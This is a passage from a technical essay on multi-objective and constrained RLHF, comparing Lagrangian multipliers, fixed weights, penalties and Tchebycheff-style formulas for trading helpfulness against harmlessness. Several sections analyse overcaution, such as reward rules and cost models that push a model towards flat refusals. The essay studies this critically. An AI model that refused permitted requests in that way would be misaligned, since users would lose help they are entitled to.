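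Damping also resolves ties. In the three-response example with a threshold of 6 and λ = 1, the quadratic term makes the 40–60 mixture of A and C the only maximum of the augmented Lagrangian. However, damping does not make a stochastic policy choose B, because it helps training reach constrained solutions without changing what those solutions are. For a threshold of 4, a mixture of A and C is still more helpful than B, so B is not a solution of the constrained problem.

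### PI control does the same thing

Many deep learning researchers leave the Lagrangian alone and change the multiplier's update. Let v be the current violation, meaning how far the policy falls short of its constraint. The ordinary update adds ηv to λ. *PI control* also adds ω times the change in v since the previous step:

new λ = λ + ηv + ω(v − previous v).

The name stands for "proportional–integral". Summing the updates cancels the changes in v except for the latest value. Apart from a constant that depends on the starting point, λ is then η times the sum of past violations (the integral part) plus ω times the current violation (the proportional part). The proportional part shrinks as soon as the violation does, so the multiplier starts to ease off before the policy reaches the limit.

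*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method apply the same damping. The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian weights the constraint by an ordinary multiplier plus c times the current violation, which matches PI control when ω = c. With an equality constraint and matching starting values, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of policies, even with a standard optimiser such as Adam. With an inequality constraint, the floor at λ = 0 makes their paths differ, but they have the same stable solutions, provided no constraint is exactly at its limit with a multiplier of zero.

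The safety experiment by Li and colleagues also used PI control, replacing the latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one. This corresponds to setting ω equal to η, except that they applied the update to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. Degrave and Korshunova advise against this because λ then can't become exactly zero when the constraint is slack.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also prove that, with a large enough ω and small enough step sizes, training is stable near every constrained solution that satisfies standard regularity conditions. With suitable step sizes, raising ω never makes a stable solution unstable. The damping therefore affects which solutions training can reach, although Degrave and Korshunova say it affects only the speed. Too large an ω makes the problem ill-conditioned and can slow convergence.

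These guarantees are local, so the run must start close enough to a solution. They also require one policy step for each multiplier update. If training takes several policy steps with λ frozen, every step after the first follows the plain weighted sum, which may push the policy out of the dent. This matters in practice because RLHF code often takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. For that case, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly, because its quadratic penalty still acts while the multiplier is frozen.

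The cosine example demonstrates this most clearly. Ramirez and colleagues started at x = 0.5 and λ = 0, with step sizes of 0.01 for x and 0.3 for λ. With damping (ω = 12), training had recovered the constrained solution after 1,000 steps at every limit they tested. Without damping, it either oscillated around the solution or stopped at one end of the range of x.

### Retraining with the final multiplier

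When a damped run settles on a solution that exactly meets its constraint, the violation is zero, so the damping term is also zero and only the ordinary multiplier remains. In the runs by Ramirez and colleagues, at every limit, this multiplier reached the solution's own multiplier, which is 0.75 for ε = 0.6. The weighted sum then has zero slope at x\*, so the solution satisfies the first-order condition.

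But at that weight, x\* is the worst point on the dial, so retraining from a different starting point, even one close to x\*, would lead to one end of the dial.

The caution model behaves the same way. For a threshold of 4.2, its constrained solution is θ = 0, where the multiplier is 1. But with the weight fixed at 1, the weighted sum is lowest at θ = 0. A quadratic penalty with c above 0.32 turns this point into a local maximum, so a damped run can stay there. Once the developer removes the damping and freezes λ, the model drifts towards constant answering or constant refusal.

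The claim that a Lagrangian method is "just a tuned fixed weight" can therefore mean several things. Under the usual regularity conditions, the final policy always satisfies the first-order condition of the weighted sum at λ\*. Whether retraining at that weight gives the same policy depends on what kind of point it is:

| Final policy, as a point on the weighted sum at λ\* | Result of retraining at λ\* |
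|---|---|
| The only global maximum | The same policy, if training reaches the maximum |
| One of several tied maxima | Any of the tied policies |
| A local maximum, with a higher one elsewhere | The same policy only from a suitable starting point |
| Not a maximum | A different policy |

The claim is fully true only in the first row. A KL penalty guarantees that the first row applies when the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a network could fall in any of the four rows.

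A developer can test for the case in the last row without retraining from the start. After the Lagrangian run settles, they can freeze λ, remove any damping, and continue training from slightly altered copies of the final policy. If the copies return to that policy, it is at least a local maximum of the weighted sum. If they steadily move away, the multiplier's updates were holding the policy in place.

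## Why an adaptive multiplier can outperform a set of fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier in Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and reported that it beat them all. In theory, a Lagrange multiplier that has converged is a fixed weight, so training with that weight from the start should do equally well. The result need not contradict the theory, because the runs probably differed in other ways besides whether the weight could change.

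### The Safe RLHF experiments

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers ranked responses for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and a new cost model, and trained the language model to maximise reward under a limit on average cost. From the second round, they added prompts they had written to provoke harmful responses from the latest model.

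Crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. These results are good evidence for the whole procedure, but weak evidence about the multiplier, because each round also brought new prompts and new scores.

The comparison with fixed weights is a separate experiment, most likely from the first round. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, giving each model separate win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues judged the improvement inferior to Safe RLHF's. They plot how the multiplier changed during the first round but don't give its final value.

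### How the update rules change the KL penalty

Appendix B.3 of the Safe RLHF paper gives the algorithm. Let k be the log of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, so that the average of k is the KL divergence. The algorithm charges half the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost:

adjusted reward = r − (β/2)k,

adjusted cost = c + (β/2)k.

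It then subtracts λ times the adjusted cost from the adjusted reward and divides by 1 + λ. Since c = −g, the policy maximises

{E[r] + λE[g] − (1 + λ)(β/2)KL} / (1 + λ).

For a given λ, the division doesn't change which policy is best. The KL coefficient relative to the weighted sum E[r] + λE[g] is therefore (1 + λ)β/2, which grows with λ.

Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from making the training signal very large. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also divides by 1 + λ in its Lagrangian version of PPO, the training algorithm that Safe RLHF uses. Dai and colleagues explain that they split the KL penalty evenly because of this division.

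Appendix B.2 describes ordinary RLHF, which subtracts the whole penalty, βKL, from the reward. Dai and colleagues do not state which coefficient the fixed-weight runs used. If those runs followed Appendix B.2 with r + λg as the reward, which is an inference, their coefficient stayed at β = 0.1 for every weight:

| Weight λ | KL coefficient under B.3 | KL coefficient under B.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
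| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5.05 | 0.1 |

The two coefficients are equal only at λ = 1. At a weight of 100, the fixed-weight run would have had about a fiftieth of the penalty that Safe RLHF applies at the same λ. A weaker penalty lets the policy score higher on the reward and cost models, but it also lets the policy drift further into text that those models score too highly and that GPT-4 might well mark down.

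The objectives may have differed even at λ = 1. Both appendices add a loss, called PTX, that trains the model to reproduce Alpaca's training examples. Its coefficient in the first round was 8. For Safe RLHF, Appendix B.3 does not divide this loss by 1 + λ, so its coefficient relative to E[r] + λE[g] is 8(1 + λ), or 16 at λ = 1. For the fixed-weight model, it would be 8 under Appendix B.2. PTX would then have pushed the Safe RLHF model more strongly towards ordinary, competent answers than the fixed-weight model at the same λ.

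In the three-response example, with β = 5, a uniform reference model and a threshold of 9 on expected harmlessness, the ordinary Lagrangian method settles at λ = 2.5. With the split penalty, λ reaches 9.9, because each increase in λ also strengthens the pull towards the reference model. A developer who then retrained with a fixed weight of 9.9 and a KL coefficient of 5 would get a model that almost always refuses. To recover the split-penalty policy, the developer would have to raise the KL coefficient to (1 + 9.9) × 5/2, or about 27.

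The split also limits which thresholds the policy can meet. As λ grows, the policy approaches the one that maximises E[g] − (β/2)KL. In the example, that policy has an expected harmlessness of 9.34, so if the developer set the threshold at 9.5, λ would grow without bound. With the plain penalty, each threshold below 10 can be met with a finite λ.

### How the multiplier moves

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

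ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ,

where J is a moving average of how far the cost exceeds its limit, and α is 0.01 in the first round. Training starts at λ = 1. If the average cost is 5 points too high, the first update raises λ by about 5 per cent.

For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²J per update, so it changes slowly when it is small. With the average cost 5 points below the limit, λ takes about 180 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1 and another 1,800 to reach 0.01. A slack constraint should have a multiplier of zero, but this rule may leave a noticeable weight on harmlessness for much of the run.

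The multiplier may also not have converged when training ended. In the first round, the policy's learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which reduces it towards zero, so the policy would have stopped changing whether or not it had reached the best response to the current λ. An unconverged policy may depend as much on earlier values of λ as on the last one, and need not maximise any weighted sum.

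### A coarse grid and a different yardstick

Five of the seven fixed weights in the Safe RLHF grid were extreme, and only one lay between 0.5 and 2. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, which used reward and cost models released by Dai and colleagues, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 added more than 3 points of harmlessness. The best balance could easily lie at an untested weight.

However, a gap in the grid of weights cannot explain an advantage on both scores. In the three-response example at β = 5, a weight of 1 gives helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (4.75, 4.75), and a weight of 2 gives (1.62, 8.08). A Lagrangian run with a threshold of 6 gives (3.54, 6), which is better than each of these results on one score and worse on the other. If Safe RLHF beat the run at a weight of 1 on both trained scores, with the same penalties, the fixed-weight run had not maximised its own objective.

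The published comparison uses GPT-4's win rates instead of the scores used in training, and the two can give different rankings. Suppose a model gains 10 points on one prompt in ten and loses 1 point on each of the others. Its average score rises by 0.1 points, but it wins on only 10 per cent of the prompts. The theorem that a fixed-weight maximiser is Pareto-optimal applies to average scores, not to win rates.

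GPT-4's harmlessness grades may also have partly measured helpfulness. The grading instructions that Dai and colleagues published for their main evaluation require a safe response to also try to provide more helpful information. If GPT-4 received the same instructions here, it could have graded a flat refusal as less harmless than a safe answer with more helpful information. That would put models trained with a large weight on harmlessness at a disadvantage to a model that refused less often.

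Dai and colleagues are also unclear about whether the fixed-weight baseline used the same cost model as Safe RLHF. They write the baseline's objective with that model, but later describe the baseline as Safe RLHF without the multiplier updates or the cost model's ability to classify responses as safe or unsafe. If the baseline's cost model was not trained to classify responses, the two methods optimised different scores.

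### The control that would settle it

A researcher could test these explanations by retraining Alpaca-7B with λ fixed at the adaptive run's final value. The new run would need the same prompts, number of steps, cost model, split KL penalty and PTX loss. The researcher should run both methods with several random seeds and compare the trained models' scores and KL divergences before using GPT-4 to judge their responses.

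If the two methods then performed equally, the original advantage probably came from the grid or from mismatched objectives. If the adaptive model still did better on both trained scores at the same divergence, the way λ changed during training must have helped. A network has many local optima, and the reward weights used early in training can affect which one it reaches. A third run could replay the recorded values of λ without measuring the cost, to test whether the multiplier's feedback mattered or only the schedule it produced.

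No published study appears to have run this control on a language model. Lu and Jiang came close when they fixed their adaptive method's weights at their average values and found that neither version dominated the other. But their method doesn't enforce a threshold, and they used the average weights rather than the final ones.

The nearest test of a Lagrangian method comes from robotics. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares an adaptive multiplier with fixed weights on four simulated robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The researchers trained with many fixed weights, averaged the results over ten seeds, and took λ\* to be the weight at which the cost curve crossed the limit. The adaptive multiplier matched the performance at λ\* on two tasks, Circle1 and Goal1, and did better on the other two,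 Button1 and Push1.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the advantage to the two methods' very different learning trajectories. This is plausible, since a policy with a higher return at the same cost also has a higher weighted sum at λ\*, so the fixed-weight run must have failed to maximize its objective. But they averaged the adaptive results over the last 5 per cent of training and found that adaptive multipliers oscillate, so the average may describe a mixture of policies that no single saved model reproduces. When the Pareto front is non-convex, such a mixture can beat every individual policy, as the even mixture of A and C beats B.

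Their λ\* also comes from a smoothed curve rather than from the final multipliers of the adaptive runs. The results make it more credible that an adaptive multiplier can help by changing the path of training, but they are weak evidence about Safe RLHF. These robots had to learn their tasks through long sequences of actions, whereas a language model starts from a capable reference model and a KL penalty keeps it close to that model.

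### Tuning a step size instead of a weight

A developer who doesn't know λ\* has a practical reason to use a multiplier even if a fixed weight could give the same model. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear classifier trained on 400 points in two equal classes. The constraint requires the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed coefficients and then as step sizes for the multiplier:

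| Value | Result as a fixed coefficient | Result as a multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70.0% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes came within one percentage point of the target, while none of the fixed coefficients did. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly, or not at all, within the 10,000 training steps. The classifiers that reached the target were 84 per cent accurate. The nearest fixed coefficient, 2.15, met the constraint, but its classifier was only 74 per cent accurate.

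In almost all the successful runs, the multiplier ended at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid coefficients 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable fixed coefficient there. If 1.83 works as a fixed coefficient, interpolating between the results suggests that the acceptable range is only about 0.1 wide. Fixed weights may therefore still solve the problem, but the count of 15 against none shows that a developer has to choose a weight much more precisely than a step size, because the weight determines the target and the step size only affects how quickly training reaches it.

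A search can find the weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. They started with two coefficients, which led the network to use 84.5 and 25.3 per cent of its connections, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. After five more runs they reached 50.5 per cent, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point.

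They argue that a Lagrangian method could do this in one run with little extra computing time. In their timings, the constrained version took 1.6 per cent longer on the digit task and 5.2 per cent longer on the classifier. The digit experiment is less convincing evidence that choosing the wrong coefficient does harm, because training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven runs, including the one that kept only a quarter of the connections.

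For a language model with a KL penalty, the method of Huang and colleagues also avoids repeated training by estimating λ\* from the reference model's responses. The case for an adaptive multiplier is stronger when this estimate is unreliable, for example because the sample contains too few safe and helpful responses.

### What a threshold records

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a threshold is easier to audit. A regulator or customer can check a limit of one unsafe response per thousand, but not a coefficient of 0.8. If a developer relaxes the limit, the change is visible, whereas a lower coefficient can look like routine tuning.

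A multiplier can also help the developer detect an impossible requirement, because a λ that keeps growing may mean that the policy can't meet the threshold. But the developer first has to check how the algorithm handles the KL penalty, since the split penalty in Safe RLHF can make λ grow without limit even when the same policy class could meet the threshold.

These advantages depend on the units of the threshold. Safe RLHF limited the average output of a cost model, which is harder to interpret than a rate of harmful responses. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe, in the first round and at −3 in the next two. They also retrained the cost model each round, so −3 may not have represented the same standard in the second round as in the third. An auditor would learn more from the crowdworkers' finding that 2.45 per cent of responses were harmful than from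 either limit.

### Objections to using a threshold

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better than a constraint, which would set a sharp threshold where none exists. For instance, a developer may want a model to be less brusque without being able to name an acceptable level of brusqueness, but could reasonably set a strict limit on instructions for making weapons. "Harmlessness" covers both kinds of aim, so a single threshold on one score may be too strict for some harms and too lenient for others.

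Adaptive multipliers also need tuning. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small values can leave the constraint violated. In the classifier experiment, by contrast, step sizes from 0.00215 to 100 all worked. But that experiment used a small linear model and the full dataset at every step, so each multiplier update used the exact violation. In RLHF, the update uses an estimate from a limited number of responses, and the policy takes longer to react.

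In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) addressed the oscillations with PI control plus a third term that responds to the violation's rate of change. They reported better performance and less sensitivity to the settings. Spoor and colleagues later found that this method also needed careful tuning and did not consistently beat the ordinary update. The method can reduce oscillation, but developers must choose three coefficients instead of one step size.

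Errors in the cost model also affect how well a threshold works. The cost models of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 95.62 per cent of responses in their own test data as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the next two. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors that seem to come from alarming words. The Safe RLHF cost model gave an unsafe rating to a response that said you cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. It gave the same rating to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Training with this cost model can therefore penalise clear warnings, and a multiplier would increase that penalty whenever the average cost exceeded the limit.

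Pandit and colleagues blame part of the problem on ranking. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels and push a safe response into the unsafe range. This doesn't follow for the loss that Dai and colleagues publish, which includes both responses' labels in every comparison. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost is above zero, in the unsafe range. Each comparison with another safe response pushes its cost up with a force of at most ½, while the label in the same comparison pushes it down with a force of more than ½. Comparisons with unsafe responses also push it down, provided annotators rank those as more harmful. If the model could set each cost freely, the safe response would therefore not stay above zero.

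The errors are nonetheless real, and probably come from how the network generalises to new text. Pandit and colleagues replace the ranking with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and report about 92 per cent agreement with human judgements. Dai and colleagues had earlier used a safety classifier's output as the cost, and found it much less effective than a ranking-based cost at making the model harmless. The two studies used different data and labelling rules, so it is unclear whether rankings help or hurt. Errors in the cost model would also affect a fixed weight, but a developer who has met a stated threshold may be more likely to trust the result.

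### A fixed penalty on violations

Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed coefficient, though their objective is not a weighted sum. Leaving out the KL penalty, and writing it in terms of harmlessness, they

maximise E[r] − λ max(b − E[g], 0).

Each point of harmlessness is worth λ points of helpfulness up to the threshold b, and nothing beyond it. A weighted sum gives harmlessness the same value everywhere, so its lines of equal value are straight. The lines for the objective with a threshold bend at b, which lets it select a point inside a dent in the Pareto front.

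In the three-response example without a KL penalty, suppose the policy must always give the same response and the threshold is 4. The full answer A has a value of 10 − 4λ, the partial answer B has 4 and the refusal C has 0. B therefore has the highest value for any λ above 1.5, whereas no weighted sum ranks it first. If the policy may randomise, the 60–40 mixture of A and C again has a higher value than B.

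The penalty also makes the exact coefficient less important. Let F be penalised helpfulness, π\* the constrained solution and v the amount by which a policy π misses the threshold. If there is no duality gap and λ\* is finite, every policy satisfies F(π) ≤ F(π\*) + λ\*v. Therefore

F(π) − λv ≤ F(π\*) − (λ − λ\*)v.

For any λ above λ\*, a policy that misses the threshold scores strictly worse than π\*. With β = 5 and a threshold of 6, this penalty gives the constrained solution at every coefficient above 1.33, whereas a weighted sum gives it only at exactly 1.33. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism of fixed weights.

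Pandit and colleagues prove a looser guarantee that doesn't require a zero duality gap. They state that if helpfulness scores lie between −R and R, a coefficient λ of at least R/ε keeps the violation below ε. The bound should be 2R/ε, because the penalised policy and the constrained solution can differ in helpfulness by as much as 2R. Their constant is correct if the scores run from 0 to R. For scores from 0 to 10 and a permitted violation of 0.1, the bound requires a λ of 100, far above the 1.33 that is enough in the example. In practice, they use a moderate coefficient.

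Both guarantees apply to the policy that maximises the objective, and training may not find it. The penalty's gradient switches on when the model misses the threshold and off when it meets it. With small steps, the policy hovers near the threshold, and the penalty is active for a fraction λ\*/λ of the time. If λ\* is 1.33 and the coefficient λ is 4, the penalty is active for about a third of the steps, so the average weight on harmlessness is again 1.33. A much larger coefficient makes each correction more abrupt, and noise in the estimated harmlessness can switch the penalty on or off at the wrong time.

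The method still constrains an average, so very safe responses can make up for unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues prevented this by rectifying the cost of each response before averaging. Pandit and colleagues deliberately average first and then rectify, because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle.

Human judges preferred the new model to existing ones in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its training used a different cost model as well as a different objective, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the improvement came from replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

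## Non-linear ways of combining the two scores

Peng and colleagues rectify before averaging, while Pandit and colleagues average before rectifying. The order can affect which policy training produces when the formula is non-linear, but not when it is a weighted sum, because the average of r + λg equals E[r] + λE[g].

### Combining averages or averaging combinations

Suppose a developer multiplies the helpfulness score r by the harmlessness score g. The full answer A scores (10, 0), the partial answer B (4, 4) and the refusal C (0, 10), so their products are 0, 16 and 0. If the developer maximises the product of the averages, E[r] × E[g], the best policy is an even mixture of A and C, with 5 × 5 = 25. If the developer maximises the average of the products, E[r × g], that mixture gets 0, because every response it gives has a product of 0. The best policy is then to always give B, with 16.

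*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term *scalarised expected returns* for applying the formula to the average scores, and *expected scalarised returns* for applying it to each outcome and then averaging. *AETDICE* (2026) gives an example in which the formula is the sum of the scores' logarithms. Maximising a weighted sum selects one of two extreme actions, applying the formula to the averages selects an even mixture of them, and applying it to each outcome selects a moderate action.

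The second criterion is still linear in the policy. If f(r, g) is any formula for combining a response's two scores, then

E[f(r, g)] = Σ π(y) f(r(y), g(y)),

so each response has one fixed reward, and training is ordinary RLHF with f in place of r + λg. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy applies too. With a uniform reference model and β = 5, the product gives B 92 per cent of the time, whereas no weighted sum raises B above a third.

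Under the first criterion, a response has no fixed reward. With the product of averages, an extra point of expected harmlessness is worth E[r]/E[g] points of expected helpfulness, and this rate changes with the policy. So the developer has to estimate both averages during training and keep adjusting the weights, much as in a Lagrangian method.

The right order depends on who bears the outcome. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of medical treatment, where a patient goes through only one course and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. Someone who sends a chatbot one request is in a similar position. But a developer who wants to limit the total damage across all users has good reason to look at averages.

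*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying the formula to each step from applying it to the totals, and a developer scoring a conversation must also choose between these. If a model gives A and then C, the totals are (10, 10) and their product is 100, while two partial answers total (8, 8), with a product of 64. If the developer instead scores each message and adds the results, the first conversation gets 0 and the second gets 32. Scoring each message makes more sense here because the later refusal does not take back the dangerous instructions.

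### Tchebycheff scalarization

The best-known formula for combining averages is *Tchebycheff scalarization*. It measures how far each average falls short of its best attainable value, weights the two shortfalls, and minimises the larger one:

max{w(r_best + ι − E[r]), (1−w)(g_best + ι − E[g])}.

Here r_best and g_best are the highest attainable averages, both 10 in the example, and ι is a small positive margin. Suppose the model must always give the same response. Ignoring ι, the larger weighted shortfall is:

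| Response | Shortfalls | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 and 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| C | 10 and 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

B has a lower value than A if w is below 5/8, and a lower value than C if w is above 3/8. Every weight between 3/8 and 5/8 therefore selects B, which no weighted sum can select.

The same approach works for any Pareto-optimal policy. Let its shortfalls be a and b, including the margin so that neither is zero, and set w = b/(a + b). Both weighted shortfalls then equal ab/(a + b). A policy with a lower maximum would need smaller shortfalls on both scores, so it would dominate the first policy, which is impossible. This holds for any shape of the attainable set. The lines of equal value are right-angled corners instead of straight lines, so they can reach policies in a dent in the Pareto front.

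Qiu and colleagues give the full result in Proposition 4.7. For both stochastic and deterministic policies, a policy is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it is a minimiser for some positive weights, and if the minimiser for given weights is unique, it is Pareto-optimal. They add in Proposition 4.8 that the minimisers for some subset of the weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies, and that all minimisers for the same weight in that subset have the same pair of scores.

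This also gives the developer control on a flat stretch. Suppose the policy may randomise between A and C, and gives A with probability p. The shortfalls are then 10(1−p) and 10p, and the larger weighted shortfall is smallest when w(1−p) = (1−w)p, which means p = w. A weight of 0.4 therefore gives A 40 per cent of the time, which meets a harmlessness threshold of 6. If the reward model scores A's helpfulness 0.1 too high, the share rises only to 40.2 per cent. With a weighted sum near the tie, the same error could switch the policy from always refusing to always answering.

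However, Tchebycheff scalarization no longer selects B once the policy may randomise. At w = 0.5, the even mixture of A and C has a value of 2.5, which is better than B's 3 because lower values are better. With two similar prompts, a policy can achieve the same average without randomness by answering one with A and the other with C. A developer who wants B can get it by applying the formula to each response instead of to the average scores. At w = 0.5, the reward is −5 for A, −3 for B and −5 for C, so B is the best response to every such prompt.

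### The smooth version

Taking a maximum causes two problems. First, the smaller shortfall has no effect on the value. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, two actions score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). With a margin of 0.01 and a weight of 0.99 on the first score, both actions get a value of 0.0099, although (0.8, 0.2) is plainly worse. Second, the function has a kink where the weighted shortfalls are equal. The solution often lies there, so gradient descent tends to zigzag across the kink.

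Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with

μ log(e^(u/μ) + e^(v/μ)),

where u and v are the weighted shortfalls and μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. With two scores, this exceeds the maximum by at most μ log 2. It falls whenever either score improves, so with positive weights every minimiser is Pareto-optimal.

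With too much smoothing, the formula no longer selects points in the dent of the Pareto front. With equal weights and one fixed response, B has the lowest value in the example only if μ is below about 6.1. At μ = 10, B's value is 9.93, and A and C have 9.74. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the formula approaches a weighted sum as μ grows. Qiu and colleagues prove in Proposition 7.2 that a small enough μ reaches every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy, and that any μ is enough for stochastic policies.

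Lin and colleagues tested the method on eleven synthetic and engineering problems, training one model to produce a solution for any weight. The smooth Tchebycheff formula came closest to the true front on ten of them, and weighted sums did slightly better on the eleventh, a hatch cover design. On a rocket injector design, the missing hypervolume was 0.142 with weighted sums, 0.027 with the ordinary Tchebycheff formula and 0.011 with the smooth one. These results show that the method works on known fronts, including some non-convex ones, but none of the problems involved a language model.

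### What these formulas add on a convex front

Weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal point on a convex front, apart from limiting cases at the ends, so the non-linear formulas add no new trade-offs there. They do give control over which point is chosen when several tie for the highest weighted sum. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that when the attainable set is a convex polytope, each positive weight in the smooth formula has one optimal pair of scores, and these pairs together make up the front.

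With a KL penalty there are no ties to break, so the non-linear formulas give the same policies as a weighted sum, but at different weights. In the example with β = 5 and a harmlessness threshold of 6, the solution has a penalised helpfulness of 3.21, which is 3.11 below the maximum, and a harmlessness 4 below its maximum. Tchebycheff scalarization of the penalised scores gives this policy at w = 4/7.11, or 0.56. A weighted sum gives it at λ = 1.33, which is a weight of 0.43 on helpfulness.

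Qiu and colleagues rewrite the Tchebycheff problem as a game in which the policy maximises a weighted sum of the two scores while the algorithm shifts weight towards the score that lags. As with Lagrangian methods, the difficulty is that their guarantee covers a random mixture of all the policies visited during training, not the last one. They leave open how to train deterministic policies efficiently, which is the case where the Tchebycheff formula reaches the non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

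Lu and Jiang compared Tchebycheff scalarization with other methods of training language models. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, it ended with an accuracy of 0.44, compared with about 0.36 for equal fixed weights and 0.54 for training on accuracy alone. Lu and Jiang also found that it produced responses several times as long as their own method did.

The update rule is probably a better explanation for this than a dent in the Pareto front. The rule treats the highest score of any single response so far as the best attainable value. For accuracy, that value becomes 1 as soon as the model solves one problem, although no policy in the study averaged close to 1. The shortfall in accuracy therefore stays large, and the rule keeps moving weight to accuracy until another score falls equally far short of its best value. Lu and Jiang call their version smooth, but the published pseudocode omits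 the smoothing parameter μ and matches the update that Qiu and colleagues give for the ordinary formula.

### Products and gates for each response

Language model developers more often combine the two scores of each response. For example, OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety. Yuan and colleagues score both from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a borderline violation gets a score in between.

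OpenAI gives credit to refusals that suggest good alternatives, which fixes a problem with the plain product of the two scores. A, the dangerous answer, and C, the unhelpful refusal, both have a product of 0, so training doesn't favor either. If the reference model gives A ten times as often as C, the trained policy does too. A refusal that earns some helpfulness has a positive product, so it scores higher than A.

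Another approach is a *gate*, which changes the reward when a response fails a safety test. Meta used one for Llama 2 in 2023. If a prompt was tagged as safety-related, or the safety reward model gave the response a low score, training used only the safety score. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On a tagged prompt, this rule favours C over B because it ignores helpfulness.

Later gates also reward helpfulness on dangerous prompts. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, gives unsafe answers to such prompts a negative reward and scores safe ones by their helpfulness. If B counts as safe, it scores higher than C, and C scores higher than A. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) combines a weighted product of quality and safety with a gate that sets the reward to zero below a minimum safety level.

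A gate enforces its limit on each response more firmly than a product does. Under OpenAI's formula, a fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, more than the 0.4 given to a fully safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but the product lets enough helpfulness make up for a borderline violation. However, a gate makes the reward jump at the limit, so small errors in the safety score near that point can change the reward a great deal.

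### Results from OpenAI's safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other used safe-completions. They made the same comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's content policy:

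| | Share of responses rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. In the controlled pair, the model trained with safe-completions was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its failures there were probably less severe.

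The controlled pair is good evidence that the whole method beats refusal training, but it does not compare the product with a weighted sum. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers. A weighted sum of the same two scores might have done as well, particularly if the best partial answers score high enough to lie where the front bulges outward.

### Scale, zero point and exchange rate

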